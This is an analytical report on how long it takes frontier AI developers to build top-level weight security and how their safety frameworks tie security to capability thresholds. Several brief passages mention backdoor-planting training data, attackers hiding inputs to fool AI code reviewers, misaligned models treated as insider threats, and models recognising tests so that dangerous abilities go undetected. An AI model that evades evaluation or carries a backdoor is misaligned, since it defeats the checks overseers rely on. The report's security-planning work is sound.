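| Vet staff | 15 | | 15 | 42 | 27 |
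| Harden software | 18 | | 18 | 42 | 24 |
| Rehearse together | 6 | Everything above | 48 | 48 | 0 |

The project takes 48 months because the accelerators take that long. The building is ready nine months before them. All the work on the facility shares those nine months of slack, so if design overruns by nine months, construction has none left.

The developer could shorten the project by nine months, to 39, by buying existing accelerators instead of waiting for redesigned ones. Existing accelerators take about four months to arrive, and the developer would rely on compensating controls (substitute protections) such as restricted code and extra guards. This removes 32 months of hardware work but saves only nine months overall because the facility isn't ready until month 27, and installation and rehearsal still take a year after that. A month saved on construction would now bring the finish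 forward by a month, whereas it made no difference when the project depended on redesigned accelerators.

The result depends heavily on listing the right dependencies. In the example, vetting can finish at any time before the rehearsal, but uncleared installers would need escorts in an active Red Zone. If the developer wants to vet them first, vetting must finish by month 36, and its slack falls from 27 months to 21. Power matters even more, because if the site needs a new transformer that takes 48 months and installation has to wait for it, the project takes 60 months.

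The 48-month figure is also optimistic, even if each estimate is fair. Installation can't start until both the building and the accelerators are ready. If each has a 70% chance of being ready by month 36, and the two are independent, the chance that both are ready by then is 49%.

For this reason it is usually unwise to use up slack deliberately. The facility would have no slack left if construction took 27 months instead of 18, which is plausible for a kind of building that nobody has built before. Vetting is a partial exception because custodians of the weights need rescreening every 13 months, so those who passed in month 15 would need two more checks before the rehearsal began. The developer should set up its vetting team early but could vet many of the staff later.

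### The SL5 Task Force and optionality

The SL5 Task Force, founded in March 2025, wants developers to do the slow preparation for SL5 before they decide whether they need it, so that they can activate it soon after deciding to. The group calls this creating optionality. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, a page from the Institute for Security and Technology, the non-profit that hosted the group, describes a four-step plan to bring industry and government together, map the ways an attacker could get in, identify what current security lacks, and build prototypes to fill the gaps. At that stage the group wanted developers to be able to activate SL5 within three to six months of deciding to. By March 2026 the goal was six months, with the option in place by 2028 or 2029.

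Thiergart and colleagues wrote the March 2026 draft with a technical group of about 100 people, including security engineers from frontier developers, and a separate group of executives. They thank OpenAI's security chief and Anthropic's deputy security chief, among others, but note that the acknowledgment doesn't imply endorsement.

The SL5 draft starts from SP 800-53, NIST's general catalogue of security controls, and adds guidance only for measures that a developer must plan years ahead, such as constructing facilities, buying hardware and developing an organisation's capabilities. It leaves out most controls from existing high-security standards, even though SL5 needs them too, so a developer that carried out the whole draft would still fall short of SL5. Later versions will build on the Defense Department's rules for cloud systems that hold secret data.

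The selection rule makes sense for a first draft, because a developer that waits for a complete standard loses time on the items that take longest. But the draft applies the rule loosely. For instance, it includes a ban on wireless devices in Red Zones, which takes very little time once the room exists. It also doesn't give a duration and prerequisites for each control, so a developer has to work these out before it can calculate a critical path.

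The draft calls for developers to screen all incoming data for hidden attacks on AI models, such as training examples that plant a backdoor, but no one knows how long it will take to develop that capability. Thiergart and colleagues say that existing detectors are not good enough against sophisticated attackers and that solving the problem will take research breakthroughs. In the meantime, planners can schedule the draft's interim protection, a physically separate staging area where data waits for automated screening and people review whatever the software flags.

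In the illustrative project, the rehearsal alone takes up the six months allowed for activation, so the developer must finish everything else before it decides to activate. With redesigned accelerators, that work takes 42 months, so a developer starting in January 2027 would have the option by the end of June 2030 and miss the Task Force's target. With existing accelerators, it takes 33 months, and the developer would have the option by the end of September 2029, just meeting the target.

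Nevo argues that optionality doesn't in itself slow AI progress, because developers don't have to deploy the tools they have prepared. The forum post *Things I'd suggest to an AI lab CISO* similarly separates a project's slow part from the part that hurts productivity. Its toy example is running extra network cables through a building without using them yet. It also suggests monitoring which websites employees use, with their consent, to learn what an isolated network would break.

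This argument is convincing for cables but much less so for buildings and chips. A hardened hall and a stock of secure accelerators take money, power and engineers' time that could have gone into models. The developer can offset part of this by using the hall for ordinary work until it activates SL5.

An unused option also becomes harder to activate over time. Background checks expire and researchers adopt new tools that need an internet connection, so a developer that rehearsed activation once in 2029 might not be able to complete it within six months in 2031. Regular drills would show whether six months was still achievable.

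Activating SL5 would also cost revenue. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could protect a model connected to the internet from the most capable states, and Thiergart asked in 2025 whether a developer could keep running models for users at SL5 at all. The SL5 Task Force's current mission covers only developers' "core internal operations", according to *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)*, a page from the research training program MATS. A company might therefore have to withdraw its best model from customers when it activates SL5, which gives it a strong reason to delay the decision even if preparation has shortened the lead time.

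MATS says the group is now a security laboratory, with Thiergart as chief executive, that is building mock SL5 data centres with frontier developers. One of its listed projects is to measure how an isolated network affects researchers' productivity. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, recommends writing guidelines for protecting weights and testing them in a government facility. Prototypes like these should also make the schedule more accurate, since most of the durations for SL5 work are still guesses.

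Protecting algorithmic insights requires the same slow items. The RAND study *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) defines five levels of protection for insights. To reach one, a developer must first meet a suitable level for its weights and then add further measures. The researchers advise developers that might eventually need the top two levels to plan now for buildings, personnel programs and supply chain checks, even if full implementation is years away. They consider the lowest two levels quick to reach.

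### What to do first

RAND's eight urgent recommendations are for the period before any of this is ready. The right-hand column of the table is this report's own assessment of what would carry over in a later move to SL5, since RAND doesn't provide one.

| RAND's recommendation | What would become of it at SL5 |
|---|---|
| Write a security plan that covers all the main ways to steal weights | Stays, with revisions |
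| Keep all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems | Stays, and makes the move to an isolated network easier |
| Reduce the number of people with access | Stays |
| Make it hard to copy weights through the interfaces people use | The rules stay, but engineers rewrite much of the software |
| Start an insider threat program | Stays and grows |
| Add independent layers of defence | Some layers stay and others give way to stronger ones |
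| Hire outside experts to attack the company as a real adversary would | The practice stays, but findings about old systems expire |
| Use confidential computing | The key server and the experience stay, but chip-specific settings go |

Existing staff could probably write the plan and remove unnecessary access within a few months, but RAND calls confidential computing the hardest of these measures.

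Centralising the copies of the weights should come early, because RAND describes it as a prerequisite for many other controls. A developer can't restrict or monitor a copy it has forgotten. Suppose the weights sit in ten places, each with an independent 3% chance of a break-in per year. The chance of losing them from at least one place is about 26% a year, compared with about 6% if they sit in two places.

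Reducing access is more contentious. Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. RAND suggests that better interfaces would ease the conflict, since they can let researchers run experiments on a model without being able to copy its weights. It therefore makes sense to remove access immediately from people who never use it, and to build the restricted interface before removing access from those who do.

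Physical limits on outgoing data may take years. A developer can set a software limit on its existing equipment much sooner, although an attacker who takes control of the machine may be able to switch it off. The developer will discard the software limit when the physical one arrives, but by then it will have learned how much data legitimate work sends out. RAND's experts argued heatedly over whether such limits work and whether they seriously harm legitimate use, but a few months of measurements could settle the question of harm for a particular company.

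Some other early purchases will have to be replaced. RAND's levels are nominally cumulative, but a product that provides a control at one level may not be allowed at a higher one. The SL1 benchmark relies on commercial security products, whereas SL5 allows software only from the developer itself or an extremely reliable source. SL1 also includes backup and recovery tools, but SL5 forbids any alternative way of retrieving keys. A developer that expects to need SL5 should probably avoid long contracts for security tools that depend on an outside connection.

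### What AI can speed up

AI seems most likely to speed up software hardening. Nevo notes that leading developers' codebases can run to billions of lines, far more than people can review carefully. AI can search such code for flaws, rewrite risky parts and remove unnecessary ones. Removing code may matter most, since Thiergart argues that reaching SL5 requires radically simpler systems with fewer places to attack.

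AI could also make formal verification practical for more software. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program has a stated property, such as never sending out a protected block of memory. Few engineers can write these proofs, and Nevo wants the US defence research agency DARPA to develop methods that organisations without such experts can use. The work suits AI because a simple program can check every step of a finished proof, so nobody has to trust the AI that wrote it. People still have to confirm that the proof covers the right property, because a program that is proven never to send out a block of memory can still leak the weights through its power consumption.

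None of this shortens the illustrative project. Software hardening has 24 months of slack, so cutting it from 18 months to six leaves the total at 48 months. Suppose AI also halves the time to design the facility and specify the accelerators, and shortens the gap between chip design and volume production from 24 months to 18. The facility and the accelerators would then both be ready in month 24, and the project would take 36 months, 18 of them for construction.

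AI can improve the construction schedule, but workers still have to pour concrete and let it set. It can prepare accreditation documents, but someone has to measure the finished room's shielding. Chip factories still need time to make and test the first chips. In vetting, AI can search records much faster, but part of the evidence of trustworthiness is how a person behaves over several years.

AI would help more after the slow physical work is done. If the illustrative developer already had the hardened building and used existing accelerators, software hardening would be the longest remaining task, and the project would take 24 months. If AI cut the software work to six months, the total would fall to 21 months, and vetting would set the length of the project.

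Using AI for security work also creates risks that take time to manage. Thiergart and colleagues warn that attackers can hide inputs in code to fool AI reviewers, and they treat a misaligned or compromised model as a kind of insider threat. Review can also become a bottleneck, because developers must test and sign all code before it enters a Weight Enclave. If people can approve 100 changes a week and AI raises submissions from 80 to 300, the queue grows by 200 a week. A second model could review the changes, but if it is related to the first, it may miss the same flaws.

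Even if AI speeds up a security project, a dangerous capability may arrive before the project finishes, because AI also speeds up AI research. Suppose a developer expected the capability in month 48, the same month its protection would be ready. If AI halves the time to the capability but shortens the security project only from 48 months to 36, the capability arrives 12 months before its protection. Attackers benefit from AI too, and Nevo expects them to adopt new AI tools faster than defenders, who have to evaluate and approve a tool before using it on critical systems. The Institute for Security and Technology thought that, without a change of course, AI would probably automate AI research before developers reached SL5.

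### Whether quick wins delay the slow work

Headcount alone doesn't support the objection that starting with quick wins occupies people whom the slow work needs. Suppose a developer has 40 security engineers. Quick wins take 30 of them for six months, the facility design takes three for six months, and the accelerator specification takes four for a year. At the busiest point, the work needs 37 people. Outsiders such as architects, builders and chip makers do most of the slow work, and the forum post for security chiefs suggests that a developer can also delegate some of the preparation.

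The objection is stronger when quick wins take up the time of particular specialists. A company may have only four engineers who understand accelerator security. If they spend the first six months on quick wins, the illustrative project finishes in month 54 instead of month 48. Software engineers can spend the same six months on quick wins without delaying the project, because software hardening has plenty of slack. Managers should therefore keep the few people who write chip and building requirements away from other work, even when a quick win looks urgent.

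Controls also take staff time to maintain, which is less obvious. If a developer introduces 20 quick controls and each takes half an engineer's time to run, they will permanently occupy ten people, a quarter of its team. This favours controls that reduce later work. For example, keeping fewer copies of the weights leaves less to monitor.

Postponing the quick upgrades would still be a mistake, because a building that opens in the fourth year can't prevent a model from being stolen in the first. The slow work also produces documents that an attacker would want, including floor plans, chip requirements and lists of future custodians, and the developer has to keep these on its current systems.

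In the first month of the illustrative project, it would make sense for the chip specialists to draft requirements, a small team to choose the site and start the facility design, and most of the other security engineers to find every copy of the weights. Software hardening could begin once the quick wins are in place, around month six. The developer could start recruiting investigators at about the same time, and vet the installers before the accelerators arrive.

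## How developers tie security to capability thresholds

The leading AI developers promise stronger security once a model reaches a capability threshold, a level of ability at which the developer says that security is needed. They have not published a start date for top-level security. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, introduced this threshold-based approach in 2023. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have since published such a policy, often called a frontier safety framework.

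### How an if-then commitment works

The developer starts with a harm and works out what abilities a model would need to cause it. For example, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) rates a model "High" for biology if it can meaningfully help someone with basic training create a known biological threat. The developer then tests its models for that ability, usually with automated tests first and then with experts if doubt remains. If a model crosses the threshold, the developer must have the matching protections. At OpenAI, a High model needs security controls during development and safeguards against misuse before release. The next level, "Critical", covers abilities that would create a new kind of threat, and it requires safeguards during development even if OpenAI does not plan to release the model.

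Tying security to capability thresholds has some advantages. Strong security slows research, so it makes sense to save it for models worth stealing. A published threshold also helps security staff compete for money and engineers inside the company. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) calls this a "forcing function" and lists it among the policy's past successes.

### The timing flaw

The test result comes too late to start slow upgrades. If the developer waits for a test to show the capability before deciding on a protection, the protection gap is at least as long as the lead time, which might be two months for a new login rule and could be three years for a hardened building.

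Delaying a model's release prevents customers from misusing it in the meantime, but it doesn't prevent theft, because the weights already exist on the developer's machines. Testing can also come late or miss dangerous abilities. Google DeepMind's main assessment takes place before a new model's first outside release, by which time the weights may be months old. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that models now more often recognise when they are being tested, so a dangerous ability could go undetected.

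OpenAI ran into the timing flaw in August 2026. Its framework required it to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified a Critical security standard, which it had not done. In April 2025, it had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that, after a few days of tests, the company could not rule out Critical cyber ability in its Astra model. OpenAI paused the work on Astra that did not meet its new, stricter controls. Eleven days later, it was rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September, and the company released the model two days later.

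The new security requirements in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) include stronger isolation for untrusted code, tighter limits on internet access, and fewer standing privileges. OpenAI said the cost and delay were great, but engineers could at least start all of these measures within weeks on existing equipment. A standard that a company writes after the capability has arrived will probably consist of quick measures like these, because slower ones could not be ready in time. Many of the measures were also meant to contain Astra itself, which is a different problem from protecting the weights from spies.

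### What early warnings can and can't fix

Developers try to correct the flaw by acting before they know that a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI starts work on safeguards when a model looks likely to cross one. Its separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with Californian and European law, says the company has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule this out. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses "alert thresholds", which are meant to flag a model if its successors might reach the dangerous level before the next full assessment.

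How much warning a margin gives depends on the pace of progress. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, called for a sixfold margin in "effective compute", which is the computing power used for training, adjusted for better algorithms. If effective compute grows by a factor *g* each year, a margin of *b* gives

warning in years = ln *b* / ln *g*.

Anthropic's current policy uses ninefold annual growth as an example. At that rate, a sixfold margin gives about ten months' warning, which is enough for many software controls. Three years' warning would need a 729-fold margin, and nobody is likely to design a test that detects a dangerous ability in a model so much weaker than the one that will have it. If AI doubled the pace of progress, to 81-fold growth a year in Anthropic's example, the sixfold margin would give only five months' warning.

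Even the sixfold margin was not reliable in practice. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that its tests in one domain were not designed to establish that margin, because its techniques could not predict one with confidence. The company dropped the requirement in October 2024.

Forecasts can give a company more warning, because it can act on them before any model shows the capability. The frameworks mention forecasts but give little detail on how a company should respond to one. Google DeepMind says it may not determine specific protections until a model reaches the threshold. That is sensible for a filter on a model's answers, which engineers can adjust in days, but architects need to know the requirements before they can design a building.

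### What the current frameworks call for

The table compares Anthropic's July 2026 edition, Google DeepMind's April 2026 edition, and OpenAI's April 2025 edition, which OpenAI is rewriting. SL2+ is Google DeepMind's addition to RAND's scale. It combines SL2 with measures against insiders and well-resourced criminal groups.

| What the model can do | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
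| Help people with basic training make known biological or chemical weapons | Precautions against opportunistic theft | SL2+ | Its own High standard |
| Help experts make new ones | Roughly SL4 | No separate threshold | Halt until a Critical standard exists |
| Carry out or greatly assist serious cyberattacks | No separate threshold | SL2+ | High standard, or halt if Critical |
| Greatly speed up AI research | Roughly SL4, if the pace of progress doubles | SL3 | High standard |
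| Fully automate AI research | Roughly SL4 | SL4 | Halt until a Critical standard exists |

The companies disagree most about cyberattacks. OpenAI treats an advanced cyber model as dangerous enough to stop development, while Google DeepMind recommends a security level that does not aim to stop intelligence services. Google DeepMind accepts that states might want such a model, but argues that defenders would adapt after a theft by using automated tools, and that stronger security would slow innovation too much. Its expectation that defenders would adapt seems optimistic, because a state could use the stolen model for months before anyone discovered the theft.

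None of the three calls for SL5, even for a model that fully automates AI research. Such a model would be so valuable to a rival state that stealing it would probably be a top priority, and SL5 differs from SL4 in protecting against top-priority operations. Anthropic asks developers to show that teams backed by "top-tier states" could not cause catastrophic harm by stealing the weights, but it suggests security that RAND designed against those states' routine operations. The three may have left out SL5 because RAND considered it impossible to achieve in 2024.

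The SL4 entries are also weaker than they look. Anthropic's are recommendations for the whole industry, which the company says it "cannot commit to following" on its own. For automated AI research, the company itself plans ambitious security research projects, complete logging of important AI development work, and risk reports with outside review. Google DeepMind says the whole field must take on SL4. It also aligns its levels with RAND's goals rather than RAND's lists of measures, so an outsider can't check them item by item.

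OpenAI's frameworks describe security controls without naming the attackers those controls should stop. The Frontier Governance Framework lists encryption, approval by several people, staff screening, and limits on outgoing traffic from the environments where models run. These controls are useful, but a company could apply each of them at SL2 or SL4.

The frameworks also differ on what happens if the security isn't ready:

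- OpenAI must halt at Critical. It may lower its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without them, provided that this does not meaningfully raise overall risk, that it says so publicly, and that it stays more protective than the rival.
- Google DeepMind may continue if it judges its existing security adequate, for example because it matches what others apply to similar models.
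- Anthropic commits to delay in two situations. One is that it has a clear lead over every competitor. The other is that every competitor with a comparable model has strong protections and Anthropic has not yet matched them. Otherwise it says it would "strongly consider" a pause.

Meta and xAI published frameworks in 2025 with looser security terms. In February, Meta promised to protect its most dangerous class of model from theft as far as was technically feasible and commercially practicable. xAI's framework, published in August, was meant to stop a motivated non-state actor, a standard that does not cover intelligence services. Either company may have changed its terms since.

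### Anthropic's record

Anthropic is the best documented case because it had the first such policy and logs its changes. It published nine editions of the policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026.

The first edition defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), Anthropic's own scale, which doesn't correspond to RAND's levels. For ASL-3, the company promised to harden its security against non-state attackers and provide some defence against states. It also committed not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

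In October 2024 Anthropic replaced the detailed ASL-3 requirements with a general standard that the company should be highly protected against most attackers. The standard excluded state programs that specifically target the company. Anthropic also published a non-binding description of the controls it planned, which included requiring several people to approve access to weights, allowing only approved software on staff computers, planting fake weights as traps for intruders, and sweeping for listening devices. Many of these controls were already in place, and most do not require new buildings or redesigned chips.

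Seven months later, on 22 May 2025, Anthropic activated ASL-3 when it released Claude Opus 4. It did so as a precaution, because it had not shown that the model was over the threshold but could no longer rule out that the model would help people make weapons. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers added safeguards in 2025 for the same reason. Anthropic's activation is the strongest evidence that if-then commitments can work, because the company had named a threshold, prepared in advance, and had protections ready when the doubt arose. It also faced an easier version of the problem, since it could put those protections in place within months.

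On 14 May, eight days before the activation, Anthropic narrowed what the ASL-3 standard had to cover. It had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The new edition excluded all sophisticated insiders and any insider whom a state had compromised. Anthropic explained that the danger with weapons came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak (a way of tricking the model into ignoring its safeguards) than through theft. It added that too few employees could steal the weights to change the risk much.

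The argument is reasonable for an employee who sells the weights to a single government that already has weapons experts. It is weaker for one who posts them online, because that leak would give many people an unguarded model. The timing also looks bad. Anthropic may have noticed the problem only while checking whether it met the standard, but outsiders cannot tell whether it corrected a mistake or removed a requirement it was about to fail.

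Under the 2025 edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, if ASL-3 safeguards were not ready, the company could use interim measures that gave the same assurance. If that was not possible, it would withdraw the model or, where the problem was security, delete the weights. The complete rewrite of February 2026 dropped this approach. It separated what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the industry, and it stopped listing the controls that future capabilities would need, because Anthropic had found such lists "overly rigid". It also added regular risk reports and a roadmap, whose goals Anthropic describes as public targets and "not hard commitments".

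The two exclusions Faisal reported from the August 2026 risk report, sophisticated insiders and state attackers with novel zero-day chains, go back to the May 2025 and October 2024 editions. The models had since become more valuable to steal. In 2025 the main concern was help with weapons, where a state gains little from a stolen copy. By mid-2026 Anthropic was approaching its threshold for AI-accelerated research, and a state that stole such a model could use it to build better ones.

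Anthropic considers that threshold met if its models could replace all its research staff at competitive cost, or if the company observes or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress that plausibly comes from automated research. In an amended securities filing of 10 November 2026, it said it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The threshold was therefore triggered early, as fixing the timing flaw would require.

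The policy recommends roughly SL4 security at this threshold, a full level above where the December 2026 press reports placed Anthropic. The level depends on the strongest plausible attackers outside any credible safety agreement. No such agreement binds rival states, so for now those attackers include leading intelligence services. But because SL4 is only a recommendation, meeting the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to reach it by any date or to delay anything in the meantime. The commitment to delay applies only if Anthropic is clearly ahead of every competitor or if every competitor has strong protections, and either would be hard to show.

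Meeting the threshold does have some consequences. A model over the threshold counts as "highly capable". If Anthropic heavily redacts a risk report covering such a model, at least one outside reviewer must see a nearly complete version and comment publicly. The company also has to carry out its security research projects, which it had launched by April 2026. These may eventually produce better protection than SL4, but it's hard to predict reliably when they will finish.

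### Weakening or correction

One reading of this record is that developers weaken their security commitments when those commitments become hard to keep. Anthropic narrowed its standard days before it had to meet it, and replaced a promise to delete weights with recommendations to others. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reserve the right to take their rivals' weaker protections into account, so a lapse at one company could be used to justify lapses at others.

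The other reading is that the early promises were mistaken and the revisions are more honest. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. No developer could meet some of the older requirements, such as the margin that nobody knew how to measure. A detailed list of controls can also go out of date and keep engineers busy with the wrong work. Not every revision has loosened the rules. An April 2026 edition of Anthropic's policy gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside assessment, credits Google DeepMind's latest edition with raising the security level for misuse risks, but notes that the framework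 still relies on internal judgment.

Industry-wide evidence gives some support to both readings. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, and much of the shortfall was therefore avoidable. The paper also found that some commitments had weakened without clear justification. Many companies promised to develop protections without specifying them in advance, and used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like a pause.

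These scores measure what companies wrote down, not how secure they are, and they involve subjective judgment. They also predate the 2026 editions, and Anthropic replaced the highest-scoring policy two months later. The law may encourage vagueness too. Stelling and colleagues note that California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, and a company is less likely to violate a loosely worded promise.

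Anthropic's argument about rivals is fairly strong for pauses, where acting alone puts a developer at a large disadvantage. It is weaker for security, because a developer that protects its weights keeps its own lead whatever its competitors do. Google DeepMind objects that strong security is of limited use to society unless everyone adopts it, since a thief can go to the least protected company. That is true if several companies have equally capable models, but not if the best-protected one is well ahead.

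The argument also doesn't explain why the frameworks contain so little about preparation. A company that can't promise to pause training until it reaches SL4 could still publish dates for the first steps of the slowest upgrades, such as ordering electrical transformers. These steps would cost far less than a pause, and none of them depends on capability tests.

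## Choosing start dates when the timing of capability is uncertain

A developer that wants to publish dates for its slowest upgrades has to choose them before it knows when a dangerous capability will arrive. If it knew the date, the choice would be simple:

latest start = date of need − lead time

Each protection has its own latest start date. Suppose a developer will need SL5 on 1 January 2031. The illustrative SL5 project with existing accelerators takes 39 months, so the developer must start it by 1 October 2027, while a login rule that takes two months can wait until November 2030. If the developer will instead need SL5 on 1 January 2029, it had to start the project by 1 October 2025, which has already passed.

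### Expected months of exposure

Since nobody knows the date of need, a planner can treat it as a random quantity, *T*, measured in months from now. *F*(*t*) is the chance that the need has arrived by month *t*. A project that finishes at month *L* is late with probability *F*(*L*), and the expected length of the protection gap is the area under *F* from 0 to *L*:

expected months of exposure = ∫₀ᴸ *F*(*t*) d*t*

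A month when the project is unfinished is exposed only if the capability has already arrived. For month 20, the probability of this is *F*(20). Adding the probabilities for every month before *L* gives the expected number of exposed months.

As an illustration, suppose *F* rises in straight lines between these points:

| Months from now | 0 | 12 | 24 | 36 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the need has arrived | 0% | 10% | 25% | 50% | 75% |

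A 39-month project started now has a 53% chance of being late. Its expected exposure is the area under *F*, which is about 8.7 months: 0.6 for the first year, 2.1 for the second, 4.5 for the third and 1.5 for the last three months. That average includes the cases where the project finishes in time. When it is late, it is late by about 16 months on average.

If the developer waits a year before starting, the chance of being late rises to 66% and the expected exposure rises by about seven months, to 15.9 months.

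### The best date to finish

Finishing early also has a cost. Let *c* be the cost of each month the protection is in place before it is needed, including guards, unused equipment and slower research. Let *h* be the cost of each month of exposure, roughly the chance of a theft that month multiplied by the damage it would do.

Now suppose the planner considers moving the finish from month *t* to a month later. With probability *F*(*t*), the need has already arrived, and the delay costs *h*. Otherwise, the delay saves *c*. The best date is the one where the expected cost and the expected saving are equal:

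*h* × *F*(*t*) = *c* × (1 − *F*(*t*)), so *F*(*t*) = *c* / (*c* + *h*)

Shops use the same rule to decide how much perishable stock to order. If finishing a month late is as bad as finishing a month early, the developer should finish when the chance that the upgrade is needed reaches 50%, which is month 36 in the example. If finishing a month late is nine times as bad, it should finish when the chance reaches 10%, at month 12. A 39-month project can't meet either date, so the best choice is to start now.

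Waiting a year to start adds 7.1 expected months of exposure and saves 4.9 expected months of paying for protection too early. Starting now is therefore better unless a month of exposure is less than about two-thirds as bad as a month of paying too early.

This helps because *h* is very hard to estimate. Suppose being early costs $50 million a month and an exposed developer has a 1% chance of a theft each month. Starting now is cheaper than waiting a year if a theft would do more than about $3.4 billion in damage. The planner therefore doesn't need to know whether the true figure is $10 billion or $100 billion.

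The best finish date also depends on whose losses count. Nevo gives the example of a foreign state that plants a backdoor in a model for use in wartime, which doesn't affect the company's profits in peacetime. If the company loses only half of *c* from a month of exposure but the country loses 9*c*, the best finish is month 52 for the company and month 12 for the country. This 40-month difference is a reason for a government to help pay for early work or set deadlines.

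### Committing in stages

A developer that starts now doesn't have to commit to the whole project. It can buy designs, sites and places in suppliers' queues, and decide on the rest when it knows more. In the 39-month project, the main decisions would come at these points:

| Month | Decision | What the developer keeps if it stops before the next decision |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Pay for the design, an option on land and deposits to suppliers | The design, and any reservations it can use for ordinary data centres |
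| 6 | Build the facility | A hardened hall that it can use for ordinary work |
| 23 | Order accelerators | Machines that it can use elsewhere |
| 33 | Activate SL5 | |

Suppose the project costs $2 billion in total and the first stage costs $80 million. A developer that waits six months for better evidence before spending anything will finish at month 45 at the earliest, with 12.1 expected months of exposure. A developer that pays for the first stage now can look at the same evidence in month 6 and still finish at month 39, with 8.7 expected months of exposure. If the evidence is reassuring, this developer can stop the project, having lost at most 4% of the budget.

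The savings depend on suppliers selling reservations cheaply. A transformer maker with a full order book may demand a large deposit or a firm order. A firm order carries less risk for a developer that is building other data centres, because it can install the transformer in one of those. Nevo suggests that the government consider strategic reserves of critical AI components, similar to the US petroleum reserve, which would spread the cost of keeping parts ready across the industry.

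Staging also gives managers several chances to postpone the project. Each stage is expensive, and a new model will usually need the same money and engineers. A developer could reduce this risk by deciding in advance that each stage goes ahead unless specific evidence justifies stopping, and by making a named executive responsible for any delay.

### Current evidence on timing

The relevant forecast depends on what the protection is for. Thiergart and colleagues see SL5 as mainly useful for protecting a developer that is close to fully automating AI research. At that stage, they argue, a model's economic value comes increasingly from internal research rather than from serving customers. In March 2026 they cited OpenAI's expectation of automated researchers by 2028 and a statement by Anthropic's chief executive that AI might be only one or two years from autonomously building its next generation.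 A 39-month project started in January 2027 would finish at the end of March 2030, too late on either forecast. Both companies have a commercial interest in sounding close to a breakthrough, but they also see models that outsiders don't.

The most detailed outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data on models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI, and saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

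The estimate relies heavily on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. The figure for all developers may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. The estimate may also not apply to research problems without clear answers.

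Outsiders can't check the strongest part of METR's case because, according to METR, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR also says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The redactions make the assessment less persuasive than METR's level of access suggests. Still, Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR takes no payment from Anthropic and that its staff had not expected to find substantial acceleration. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

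By contrast, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of the company's own AI research and development, although AI was automating some parts. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) adds that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. But in a November interview, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International. An Arabic version of a Financial Times interview with him (موريس, 2026) is headlined *«ديب مايند»: نماذجنا للذكاء الاصطناعي تطور نفسها* ("DeepMind: our AI models develop themselves").

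METR and Google could both be right, since they studied different companies and AI may help one more than the other. AI could also contribute a lot to Google's progress without speeding it up, if other sources of progress have become harder to find. Each developer should therefore base *F* mainly on its own internal data and treat another company's acceleration as a warning.

Forecasts of full automation go beyond this evidence. Mowshowitz quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated from Anthropic's internal data that Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. Extrapolations like this assume that the last, hardest parts of research will be automated as smoothly as the first. There is some contrary evidence from the research group Epoch AI, which gave six models 11 realistic tasks from its own work, including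 drafting short research articles, and concluded that AI could not yet automate that work (Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*).

The illustrative curve gives a 25% chance that the need arrives by the end of 2028, which is probably too low for a leading developer, given METR's findings and the companies' own forecasts. Anthropic may already need SL4. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the company's models had crossed its early warning threshold by 15 July, almost four months before Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold.

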